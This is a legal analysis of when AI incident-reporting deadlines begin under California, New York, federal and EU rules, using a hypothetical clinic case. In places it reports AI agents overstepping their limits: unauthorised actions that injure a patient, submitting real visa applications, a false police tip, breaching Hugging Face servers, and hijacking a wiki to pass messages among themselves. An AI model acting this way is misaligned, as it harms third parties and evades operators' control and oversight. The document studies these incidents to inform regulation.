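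Some companies disclosed earlier than they had to. Microsoft filed under Item 1.05 in January 2024 about a breach that it said had not had a material impact on its operations. That May, the head of the SEC's corporation finance division asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had determined to be material and to disclose others under a different item. Such early filings are some evidence that a determination trigger doesn't always produce late reports. This evidence may not apply to AI developers, though, because a public company that keeps quiet risks lawsuits from its shareholders, while reports under the RAISE Act are confidential and a failure to report may go unnoticed.

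### The General Motors ignition switch

American vehicle-safety law shows how a company can delay a report by being slow to make the decision that triggers it. A manufacturer must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) when it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect is related to safety. NHTSA's rules allow five working days from that determination.

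General Motors (GM) fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, and the airbags could fail to inflate in a crash. GM's engineers knew about the stalling by 2005, but the company classed it as a customer convenience issue. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number, which confused colleagues who later investigated why only the older cars had the problem.

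A GM committee considered the matter in December 2013 but wanted more information. It decided on a recall on 31 January 2014. GM notified NHTSA on 7 February, five working days later, which was on time if counted from the committee's decision.

The authorities counted differently, and in May 2014 GM admitted that it had failed to notify NHTSA in time and agreed to pay $35 million, the maximum civil penalty then available. In 2015 it agreed to forfeit $900 million to settle a criminal case, in which prosecutors said that some GM staff had known by about spring 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

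To address manufacturers that delay deciding, NHTSA holds that the duty to report begins when a manufacturer determined, *or should have determined*, that a safety defect exists. A federal court adopted that position in 1983 in a case about GM's brakes. NHTSA also treats a company's conduct as evidence of what it had decided. In 2010 it sought a penalty from Toyota over sticking accelerator pedals, pointing out that Toyota had sent repair instructions to distributors abroad almost four months before it told NHTSA about the defect. Toyota paid $16.4 million without admitting a violation.

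An AI developer could leave similar evidence. If the clinic developer had quietly withdrawn the agent from other hospitals on 10 March, it would struggle to argue that nobody believed before 16 March that anything serious had happened.

The "should have determined" standard goes further than New York's second limb, reasonable belief, because it can reach a manufacturer that failed to investigate. But most of GM's delay would have been a problem under New York's wording too. GM's staff had the important facts but hadn't drawn the official conclusion, the situation that limb addresses.

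### Illinois and the FRONTIER bill

Illinois dropped the determination trigger. The 72 hours run only from when a developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so there is no second date to dispute. A developer operating in both Illinois and New York can meet both deadlines by counting from the reasonable-belief date.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply the same trigger nationally, with reports going to a new Under Secretary in the Department of Commerce. The relevant subsection is headed "Discovery of a critical safety incident", but its text uses reasonable belief, which suggests that the drafters saw little difference between the two. This is only faint support for reading California's "discovering" the same way.

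The bill would change the deadlines in the clinic case mainly through its definition of an incident. Loss of control and unauthorised access to model weights would count even if nobody was hurt. The engineer who saw the agent's unauthorised actions on 3 March might have had enough facts that day. If so, the report would have been due on 6 March, three days before the clinic complained. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so the developer could argue that odd log entries didn't amount to one.

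Penalties for late reports would also be higher, at up to $1 million per violation, and each day late would count as a separate violation. Developers of every size would be liable. A report due on 6 March and filed on 19 March would be 13 days late and could bring a penalty of up to $13 million.

The federal wording may also make some false alarms reportable. New York, like California, requires a report only if an incident actually occurred, but the federal duty begins when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one did. A developer that reasonably believed on Monday that it had lost control of a model, and found on Friday that it hadn't, might still have owed a report on Thursday.

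The bill does use a determination trigger for the licensed verification organisations that the largest developers would have to hire. If such an organisation determines that a model's safeguards are so inadequate that they pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. These organisations have less reason than developers to delay an unwelcome determination, though the developers are still their clients.

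Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). In August, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face breach (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

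### The federal cyber-incident rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) also sets a 72-hour deadline that starts when an organisation reasonably believes an incident has occurred. It will require organisations in sectors such as energy, health care and information technology to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

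CIRCIA's reporting period starts when the organisation "reasonably believes" that an incident has occurred. On its face, this requires the organisation to hold that belief, whereas New York's wording requires only that it have facts that would support the belief. An organisation that had the facts but sincerely didn't conclude that an incident had occurred might therefore have a defence under CIRCIA that it wouldn't have in New York.

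CISA narrowed that opening when it proposed detailed rules in April 2024. It accepted that an organisation may need some preliminary analysis before forming a reasonable belief, but expected this to take "hours, not days". It also expected technical experts, not senior executives, to form the belief. In the clinic example, this suggests that the duty would begin with the incident lead on 12 March, not with counsel on 16 March. New York's office could adopt the same approach.

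The clinic's developer probably wouldn't owe a CIRCIA report, because the duty falls on the organisation that experiences the incident. The clinic might owe one if it were large enough to be covered. Reporting becomes compulsory only when a final rule takes effect. CISA missed its original October 2025 deadline for the rule and moved its target to May 2026.

### The White House demand

In October 2026 the White House asked for a faster response than any of these laws require. Anthropic had disclosed that a model under test could not load a practice copy of a government form, so it found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, responded by telling developers to report and immediately remedy rogue behaviour, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). It also warned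 that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The demand was for immediate disclosure, but "immediately" needs a starting point. In another incident that Anthropic disclosed, one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic detected this in late September and the police heard about it in early October. The notice came perhaps a week or two after detection but more than two months after the event, and the police complained about the whole delay.

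A task force's announcement doesn't by itself create a legal duty with penalties, as a statute can. At its first formal meeting, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on what they call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The guidance includes incidents that affect no one outside the company, so it covers events that the state laws leave out. It also provides channels for sharing near-misses.

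The guidance asks developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did. Those records would help prevent future incidents, but as Hoefer points out, they could also help a prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. In November the task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Federal leniency wouldn't bind New York's Attorney General, who could still use the logs to argue that the 72 hours started earlier than the company claimed.

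## Becoming aware of an incident: the European Union rule

The European Union's AI Act has two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73, which applies to providers of high-risk systems, counts time from when a company becomes "aware" of an incident. The Act doesn't define the word, but European data-protection regulators have applied it to companies since 2018. Article 55, which already binds frontier developers, doesn't mention awareness. It requires a report "without undue delay", and a voluntary code sets the number of days.

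### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty in Article 55(1)(c). A provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report relevant information about them to the AI Office, along with possible corrective measures. The provider is the company that develops the model and puts it on the market under its own name.

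What counts as undue delay depends on the circumstances, so the Act alone doesn't give a developer a fixed number of days to report. The European Commission's 2025 code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, sets fixed deadlines. Signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means, and the AI Office would probably still compare its reporting times with the Code's deadlines.

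| Type of harm | Initial report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The reporting periods run from when a signatory becomes "aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". They apply if the model led to the harm, directly or indirectly, or if the signatory suspects with reasonable likelihood that it did. A signatory therefore has to report before it is sure of the cause, which the factual reading of California's law wouldn't require.

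The sensible reading of "involvement" is that a model must seem to have played some part in the events that led to the harm. Suppose a developer learns on 1 June that a hospital was using its model when a patient died, but has no reason until 20 June to think that the model contributed. The ten-day clock would then start on 20 June. If "involvement" were taken literally, the clock would start on 1 June and the report would be due on 11 June, before the developer had anything to report.

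The five-day category is also awkward because a cybersecurity breach isn't one of the four outcomes in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any other interpretation. A signatory could therefore argue that a theft of model weights isn't reportable if it hurt nobody, although the category would then cover little.

The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, what the company has done, and what it recommends. If the company doesn't know something yet, it notes that and files anyway. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. As in California, the required contents don't include the date the company became aware of the incident.

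Signatories must also look for incidents by monitoring media reports, research papers and incident databases, and by giving users and outsiders a clear way to report problems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The Code thus partly fills the gap that New York's reasonable-belief trigger leaves for developers that fail to investigate, since a signatory that ignores outside warnings breaks this commitment even if its reporting clock has not started.

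The AI Office began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Act allows fines for negligent as well as intentional infringements, so a developer that became aware of an incident late through carelessness could still be fined. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

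### The two parts of Article 73

The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires a provider of a high-risk system to report an incident immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means unlawful conduct that harms people in several member states.

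The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. Suppose a hospital tells a provider on 1 June that its diagnostic system missed a condition and a patient suffered serious harm. If the provider's engineers reproduce the error on 4 June, the report is due immediately. If they are still testing on 16 June, the provider must report anyway, but it may send an incomplete report and finish it later.

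For the 15-day limit to work, awareness must begin when the provider knows of the harm and has some reason to connect its system to it, even if it hasn't yet established that the system caused it. A serious incident is by definition one that *leads to* the harm, so a provider could argue that it isn't aware of one until it has established that link. But by then it would already have to report immediately, and the 15-day limit would have almost no purpose.

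The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) indirectly supports that reading. When infrastructure fails, the provider may not know within two days whether the disruption is irreversible, although irreversibility is part of the definition of a serious incident. The Commission says the provider should submit an initial report in that case. It evidently thinks a company can be aware of a serious incident before confirming that it meets every part of that definition.

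A European Union (2025) regulation for banks and other financial firms has a similar two-part deadline. A firm must report a major IT incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Classification is the firm's own decision, much like a determination under New York's RAISE Act, and the 24-hour limit stops the firm from delaying its report by putting off that decision. The 15-day limit in Article 73 similarly stops a slow investigation into causes from delaying a report.

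### Why a deployer's awareness may count

Under Article 73, the 15 days run from when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as a hospital or an employer. If a deployer's awareness could start the provider's 15 days, a provider might miss its deadline before anyone had told it about the incident.

The better reading is that the deployer's awareness matters only when the deployer has to report. Article 73 also uses the phrase "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" when it allows an incomplete report, and there the phrase must mean whichever of them is reporting. In its draft guidance, the European Commission also counts the provider's 15 days from when the provider itself becomes aware.

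A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, which the Commission interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the Commission would treat it as unreachable, and the provider's duties would pass to the deployer. The two readings therefore differ by about a day if everyone follows the rules. They differ by much more if a deployer such as a hospital waits a month before it complains, and the provider would have a strong objection to counting that month against its deadline.

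### When Article 73 applies

The European Union's AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the main duties of their providers. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it still applies from 2 August 2026, the general start date in *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

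Article 73 formally applies already, but it covers very little until the high-risk rules start. The Omnibus's recitals suggest that its drafters saw Article 73 as part of the same package. A recital on machinery lists it among the requirements that new rules must reflect by August 2028, "to ensure alignment" with the start of the high-risk rules. Most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will stay outside them until their design changes significantly.

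The guidance isn't final either. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the draft appeared on 26 September 2025, and companies could comment until 7 November. The Future of Privacy Forum reported in late July 2026 that the Commission still hadn't published a final version. The draft has several blank placeholders and doesn't explain what "aware" means.

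### What "aware" means in data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the obvious place to look for a definition of "aware". It gives a company 72 hours to notify the regulator after becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The duty falls on the controller, the company that decides why and how to use the data. A processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf, must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay.

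The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, treats a controller as aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. After a first warning, the controller may carry out a short investigation to find out whether a breach has happened, and the Board doesn't regard it as aware during that time. The controller works out how the breach happened and how many people it affected after the reporting period has begun.

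The Board's examples show how short the investigation may be. If a company loses an unencrypted USB stick, it is aware when it realises the stick is gone, even if it can't tell whether anyone has read the contents. If a stranger sends a company proof that they received a customer's data, the company is aware at once. A company that notices a possible intrusion in its network may check first, and becomes aware when the check confirms that someone has compromised the data.

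A company also cannot avoid becoming aware by not investigating a warning. If it fails to act promptly and a breach did occur, the Board's guidance allows regulators to treat that as a failure to notify. The European test is therefore close to the one in California's *Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery*, where the limitations period starts when a reasonable investigation would have found the facts.

Under the Board's guidance, a controller counts as aware of a breach at its processor once the processor has told it. In an earlier draft, the controller's deadline ran from when the processor became aware. The change seems to make the deadline depend on how quickly the processor reports the breach to the controller, a problem that Ireland's Data Protection Commission faced in 2020.

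### The Twitter decision

A bug in Twitter's Android app made some users' protected tweets public when they changed their account's email address. It affected at least 88,726 people in Europe. Twitter International Company, in Dublin, was the controller for those users, and its American parent, Twitter, Inc., was its processor.

On 26 December 2018 an outside researcher reported the bug through a programme that pays people for finding security flaws. A contractor assessed the report and passed it to Twitter, Inc. on 29 December. Twitter, Inc.'s security staff reviewed it on 2 January, after the holidays, and brought in the legal team, which decided on 3 January to treat it as an incident. On 4 January staff opened an incident ticket but failed to add the data protection officer, so the news didn't reach the Dublin company. The officer learned of the breach on 7 January, and the Dublin company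 notified the regulator on 8 January.

Twitter argued that the controller became aware on 7 January and had therefore reported well within 72 hours. The Data Protection Commission held that the controller should have been aware by 3 January at the latest, so the notification was about two days late. The Commission accepted that a controller normally becomes aware when its processor informs it. But a controller has to make sure that its processor has an effective way of informing it, and if that process fails, the controller can't excuse a late notification by saying it didn't know.

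The Irish regulator fined the company €450,000 for the late notification and for poor records of the breach. Other national regulators had objected to the draft decision, and the European Data Protection Board told the Irish regulator to increase its proposed fine. The Board didn't require it to change its finding about when the company should have been aware of the breach.

The regulator chose 3 January because the lawyers at Twitter, Inc. had by then recognised the bug as a potential data breach. It considered this sufficient even though nobody had finished investigating the bug and the people who knew about it were in another company on another continent.

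### How far this carries over to AI

The AI Office and national authorities will probably start from the data-protection test, since that test applies to the same word in a law with a similar purpose. Many companies will have to apply both laws to the same incident, and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) advises them to align their AI reporting processes with those for the GDPR. The European Commission acknowledges that the duties may overlap and has promised to explain later how they fit together.

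The certainty test is probably right for deciding whether a harm happened but too demanding for deciding what caused it. In a data breach, the compromise of the data is the reportable event. An AI provider has to connect its model or system to an injury that happened somewhere else, and it could take months to become reasonably certain of that connection. Under the AI Act the provider can't wait that long, because a reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough to require a report, and for a death Article 73 requires one as soon as the provider suspects a link.

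Providers also have less need to investigate before the clock starts. A company with 72 hours to report needs some protection from false alarms, but a provider with 15 days can do most of its checking after the clock has started and file an incomplete report if it runs out of time. I therefore expect regulators to be less patient with investigation before the clock starts, except perhaps where the two-day deadline applies.

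The *Twitter* reasoning depends partly on the GDPR's detailed rules for the relationship between controller and processor, and the AI Act has no equivalent rules for a model's provider and the rest of its corporate group. Even so, the basic argument applies to any company that blames a late report on its own failure to pass on a warning. For example, a developer's Irish subsidiary might be the legal provider in Europe, while the developer's engineers and on-call staff work for the parent in California. After *Twitter*, the subsidiary would be unwise to argue that it knew nothing until the parent told it.

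If the engineers and lawyers all work for the provider, no second company is involved, and the issue is whether the provider knows what its employees know. The relevant case law from EU courts is about attributing employees' acts to companies. *Twitter* is also a regulator's decision, and the EU's Court of Justice could take a narrower view of awareness.

### The clinic example in the Union

Suppose the clinic is in Lyon, the developer has signed the Code, and its model came onto the market after 2 August 2025. The patient's injury counts as serious harm to health, so the developer has 15 days to report it after becoming aware of its model's involvement.

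The complaint of 9 March matters more under the European rule than under the American laws. In California and New York, the developer must also know, or have reason to believe, that it lost control of the model, and the clinic can't tell from outside whether it did. The European definition doesn't mention loss of control. If the clinic writes that the developer's agent disrupted its systems and that a patient suffered serious harm as a result, the complaint alone describes everything that makes the incident reportable.

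On the data-protection test, a complaint with clear evidence would make the developer aware on 9 March. If the complaint were vague, the developer could take a short time to check it against the logs. The incident lead made the connection on 12 March, and the check should probably not have taken longer than that. Counsel's conclusion on 16 March would be too late in either case. In *Twitter*, the lawyers' decision fixed the date because they recognised a potential breach, not because they had finished a legal analysis.

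The agent also interfered with the clinic's systems without authorisation, which may count as a cyberattack under the Code's five-day category. That category doesn't require an injury, so the log entries of 3 March might be enough to start the five-day reporting period.

| Developer becomes aware | Basis | Due as harm to health | Due as a cybersecurity breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 March | The engineer sees the agent's unauthorised actions | No clock yet, as nobody knows of the injury | 8 March |
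| 9 March | The complaint describes the injury and the agent's part in it | 24 March | 14 March |
| 12 March | The incident lead confirms the connection | 27 March | 17 March |

The 8 March deadline falls a day before the clinic's complaint. The developer could fairly argue that an engineer who called some log entries odd on 3 March wasn't reasonably certain of a serious breach. But on-call staff closed a related alert on 5 March, and under the data-protection guidance a company can't rely on uncertainty that it made no effort to resolve. A cautious developer would count the five days from about 5 March.

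Different facts would shorten the deadline further. If the patient had died, the report would be due on 19 March, counting from the complaint. If the clinic counted as critical infrastructure and the agent had destroyed patient records beyond recovery, the report would be due on 11 March. The Commission's draft gives the permanent loss of patient data as an example of irreversible disruption.

Under a 1971 regulation on counting time in EU law, a period of days that ends on a weekend or public holiday continues to the end of the next working day. An Article 73 deadline that fell on 27 March 2027, the Saturday before Easter, would therefore move to Tuesday 30 March. The Code isn't legislation, so its signatories may not get the extra days.

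Article 73 probably wouldn't apply to the clinic in March 2027, because the high-risk classification rules won't have taken effect. But if the agent exposed patient records or made them unavailable, the clinic would probably have to notify the French data-protection regulator within 72 hours. That notice would be a dated official record of the incident, which the AI Office could later compare with the developer's account of when it became aware.

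### OpenAI's notifications and internal models

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026. California's officials decided that the same breach required no report. The Code's five-day category, which covers serious cybersecurity breaches, may explain the difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. That looks like a serious cybersecurity breach even though nobody was hurt.

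OpenAI also filed a report about a second incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, made about 18,000 posts and used the wiki to pass messages to one another. The takeover happened in the spring, and OpenAI confirmed it publicly on 5 September. Reuters found that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks by then. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but wouldn't give its date. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether the report was prompt. It is also unclear which deadline applied, if any did, because the takeover caused no demonstrated harm.

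Neither filing proves that OpenAI had a legal duty to report, because a company may notify a regulator out of caution. There is a serious argument that it had no such duty in the Hugging Face case. The Next Web argues that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI attributes the breach mainly to an internal research model that it never released.

The Act's wording gives that argument considerable support. As Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, the Act covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

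There are three replies, of uneven strength:

- **The released model.** OpenAI was testing two models, and only one was unreleased. The Code's deadlines depend on whether a company's model was involved, not on whether it was the main cause. If the released model contributed to the breach, the duty could apply on that basis alone.
- **Versions of one model.** The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. An unreleased version of a product already on the market might therefore fall under Article 55. Whether that helps here depends on how OpenAI built the research model.
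- **Internal use.** The Code's glossary defines "use" of a model to include use by the signatory itself, and act legal describes the reporting commitments as covering a model's whole lifecycle. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act to models that the Act leaves out.

The released model is probably the strongest basis for a duty to report in the Hugging Face case. Article 55 probably doesn't apply to a research model that a company trained separately and never released. So if the agent in the clinic example had run on such a model, Article 55 would have set the developer no deadline, however early its staff knew about the injury. GovAI recommends that lawmakers extend reporting to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

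## When an employee's knowledge counts as the company's

Discovery, determination, reasonable belief and awareness all depend on what a developer knows, and a company knows something only if the law treats some person's knowledge as the company's own. If only the directors' knowledge counted, a company could postpone its deadlines by not informing them. But counting everyone's knowledge would mean that an engineer's half-formed worry could start a 72-hour deadline before anyone else had heard of it.

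SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act do not specify when an employee's knowledge counts as the company's, although reporting laws in some other fields do. A court would therefore have to borrow a rule from disputes about property sales, company fraud, share dealing or data protection. No court is known to have applied any of these rules to an AI reporting law.

### Imputation in American law

American courts would probably start with imputation, the rule that a principal (the person or company an agent acts for) is treated as knowing what the agent knows. "Agent" here means a human representative, such as an employee, not an AI agent.

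The usual statement of the rule is in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American case law that courts often follow. Under sections 5.03 and 5.04, an employee's knowledge of a fact counts as the company's on four conditions:

1. The employee is the company's agent.
2. The employee knows the fact or has reason to know it.
3. The fact is material to the employee's duties to the company.
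4. The employee is neither acting against the company nor bound to keep the fact secret from it.

The third condition excludes much of what employees learn by chance. Unauthorised actions in an AI agent's log are material to the work of an engineer who maintains the agent, but probably not to the work of a recruiter who glimpsed them on a colleague's screen.

"Reason to know" covers only what a person could infer from facts they already have. DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, gives the example of a property sale. An estate agent who sees piles of sawdust around a building's foundations has reason to know about termites, even if the agent decides not to look further, and the law charges the seller with that knowledge. If the estate agent never visits the building, there is no knowledge to impute, and the seller may be liable only for failing in a duty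 to inspect.

In the clinic example, whether the on-call staff who closed the alert had reason to know that something was wrong depends on what the alert showed. If it showed the AI agent acting outside its permissions, they had reason to know, however quickly they closed it. If they would have had to open the logs to learn that, only what the alert displayed is imputed to the developer.

Imputation doesn't depend on whether the employee told anyone. DeMott points out that a company can't avoid it by proving that the employee broke a duty to pass the fact on, or even that the employee was following instructions to keep quiet. A developer therefore can't avoid imputation by discouraging engineers from sharing safety worries with their managers.

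For most American courts, it also doesn't matter where the employee learned the fact. If an engineer heard about the injured patient from a friend who worked at the clinic, most would look only at whether the injury mattered to the engineer's job. English courts have been stricter. In 1884, one refused to treat a company as knowing something its secretary had heard at a family gathering.

The secrecy exception could matter in a medical case. One court declined to treat what a company doctor had learned from staff in confidence as the employer's knowledge. Similarly, if one of the developer's consultants also worked for the clinic and had promised to keep its patients' records secret, the consultant's knowledge of the injury wouldn't count as the developer's.

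The exception for employees who act against the company matters most for stolen model weights. An engineer who steals and sells the weights knows about the theft from the beginning. But the engineer is acting against the developer, so the law doesn't treat the developer as knowing too. If the theft later leads to someone's injury, the reporting period doesn't start until somebody else at the company learns enough to trigger the duty to report.

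### California's statute

California has had its own rule since 1872, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 2332*. Section 2332 of the Civil Code treats a principal as having notice of whatever its agent has notice of and should pass on "in good faith and the exercise of ordinary care and diligence" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The test is what a careful employee would have reported, even if the actual employee didn't report it.

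In *Rhinock v. Price* (1933), a court applied the section against a car dealer whose sales agent had taken possession of a woman's Lincoln while trying to sell another car. The agent knew that she still owned the Lincoln, so the court treated the dealer as knowing it too. In *Herzog v. Capital Co.* (1945), the Supreme Court of California similarly held sellers liable for fraud because they hadn't revealed hidden facts that only their agent was shown to have known and concealed.

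The statute's test is least favourable to the developer in the support worker's case, because anyone who reads that an AI agent's actions injured a patient should obviously tell someone. The engineer's case is less clear. Engineers often see odd log entries, and a careful engineer might reasonably watch a minor anomaly for a few days before raising it. But unauthorised actions by an agent with access to outside systems are probably not minor.

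A developer's own policies affect this. If it tells engineers to report every unauthorised action within a day, the engineer plainly should have done so. But "ordinary care" is an objective standard, so a developer can't defend itself by saying it had no reporting policy. Having a good policy is therefore less of a disadvantage than it may seem.

A developer could argue that section 2332 doesn't apply to reporting duties. In *Lucas v. Pollock* (1992), the California Court of Appeal quoted an earlier decision under which presumed knowledge applies "only in respect of a third person dealing with the agent". A customer who deals with a salesperson is such a third person, but the state of California hasn't dealt with the developer's engineer.

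This is a serious argument, though American courts have also imputed knowledge when a government was the other party. DeMott cites *Apollo Fuel Oil v. United States* (1999), a federal tax case in which the court imputed knowledge to a company after someone put dyed, untaxed diesel into one of its trucks. California's courts don't have to follow that decision.

Developers can draw two more arguments from *RSB Vineyards v. Orsi* (2017), available from the Caselaw Access Project. Four owners converted a house into a wine-tasting room and sold it. The buyer found that the building was too weak for commercial use and demolished it. An expert testified that any qualified architect, contractor or engineer should have noticed the defects, so the buyer argued that the owners knew what their own construction professionals knew.

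The trial judge ruled that imputed knowledge isn't enough where the law requires actual knowledge. If "discovering" an incident under SB 53 means actually knowing about it, a developer might claim that no employee's knowledge can be imputed to it. But unlike the owners in *RSB*, who were individuals, a company can't know anything for itself, so this argument would mean that no company could ever discover an incident.

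The appeal court ruled for the owners on a different ground, that the professionals weren't their agents when they learned whatever they knew. Under California law an agent represents someone "in dealings with third persons", so someone who only advises a client isn't an agent. An architect might act as an agent when talking to planning officials, but not when drawing plans.

The second argument matters more for outside contractors than for employees. Courts ordinarily treat employees as agents for the work they are employed to do, though a developer could point out that its engineers, like contractors, rarely deal with outsiders. *RSB* concerned independent professionals, and a court would probably apply it only to them.

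### New York's presumption

New York's rule is broader. The leading case, the state Court of Appeals' *Kirschner v KPMG LLP* (2010), arose from the collapse of Refco, a large broker. Its chief executive had hidden hundreds of millions of dollars in bad debts, apparently since 1998. After Refco went bankrupt in 2005, a trustee acting for its creditors sued the auditors, banks and lawyers who had allegedly helped with the fraud or failed to notice it.

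A wrongdoer generally can't sue others over a fraud it took part in, so the outcome depended on whether the executives' fraud was also Refco's. The court held that it was. Courts presume that a company knows whatever its employees learn within the scope of their authority, and they don't examine case by case how likely the employees were to report it. *Chaikovska v. Ernst & Young, LLP* repeats the rule from a 1985 decision that the company is bound even if the employee never passed the information on.

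The exception is very narrow and applies only when employees have "totally abandoned" the company's interests, as they do when they steal from it. It doesn't apply when someone at a developer hides a safety signal to protect a product launch and a bonus, because the launch benefits the developer too. The New York Court of Appeals noted that companies use bonuses and share options to align employees' interests with their own. It also refused to count the damage a company suffers when a fraud comes to light, because otherwise almost every exposed fraud would fall within the exception.

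According to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *New York High Court Declines to Broaden Liability of Third-Party Professionals*, the three dissenting judges argued that a fraud which merely prolongs a company's life doesn't truly benefit it. This disagreement would probably matter little to a reporting duty, because it concerned a company's claims against its own advisers, and the majority observed that nobody disputed the usual rule where an innocent victim sues the company.

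The presumption fits the RAISE Act's second trigger well, because that clock starts with "the frontier developer learning facts", and in New York a developer is presumed to learn what its staff learn at work. Unlike California law, New York law does not require a separate inquiry into what the employee should have passed on.

### Whose knowledge must count if the duty is to work

The closest precedent for AI reporting is *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), a New Zealand case about a duty to notify. The Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, decided the case on appeal.

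In 1990 a group tried to take over Euro-National Corporation, a cash-rich listed New Zealand company, and pay for it with the company's own money. They needed NZ$18.2 million to buy a 49% stake before they could use that money. Two of the group, Koo and Ng, worked for Meridian, a Hong Kong investment manager, Koo as chief investment officer and Ng as a senior portfolio manager. They supplied the purchase money from funds that Meridian managed, through a contract to buy Asian shares and sell them back for slightly more within weeks.

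The group bought the stake on 9 November. Euro-National's independent directors then imposed conditions on the use of its cash that the group couldn't meet, and the scheme failed. But the purchase had briefly made Meridian a substantial shareholder in Euro-National. New Zealand law required a substantial shareholder to give notice as soon as it knew, or ought to have known, that it was one. Meridian gave no notice, and its managing director and board did not know that it owned the shares.

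The High Court held that Meridian had broken the law because Koo's and Ng's knowledge counted as Meridian's. New Zealand's Court of Appeal agreed. It applied an older English test and found that Koo was the company's "directing mind and will", meaning the person who really runs the company or the relevant part of it.

Lord Hoffmann, writing for the Privy Council, reached the same result without relying on that label. A company's constitution, company law and the ordinary rules of agency usually determine whose acts and knowledge count as the company's. If those rules would defeat a law clearly meant to bind companies, a court must work out from the law's wording and purpose whose knowledge was meant to count.

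The New Zealand law was meant to let the market know quickly who held large stakes. If the duty to report had begun only when the board found out, a company could have let its investment managers buy shares and reported nothing until the directors noticed. The directors would also have had a reason not to look. So the law counted the knowledge of the person who had acquired the shares with the company's authority. Koo's corrupt motive, and his wish to hide the deal from his employer, didn't change this. An American court might have hesitated to treat Koo's knowledge as Meridian's, since it could have seen him as acting against the company.

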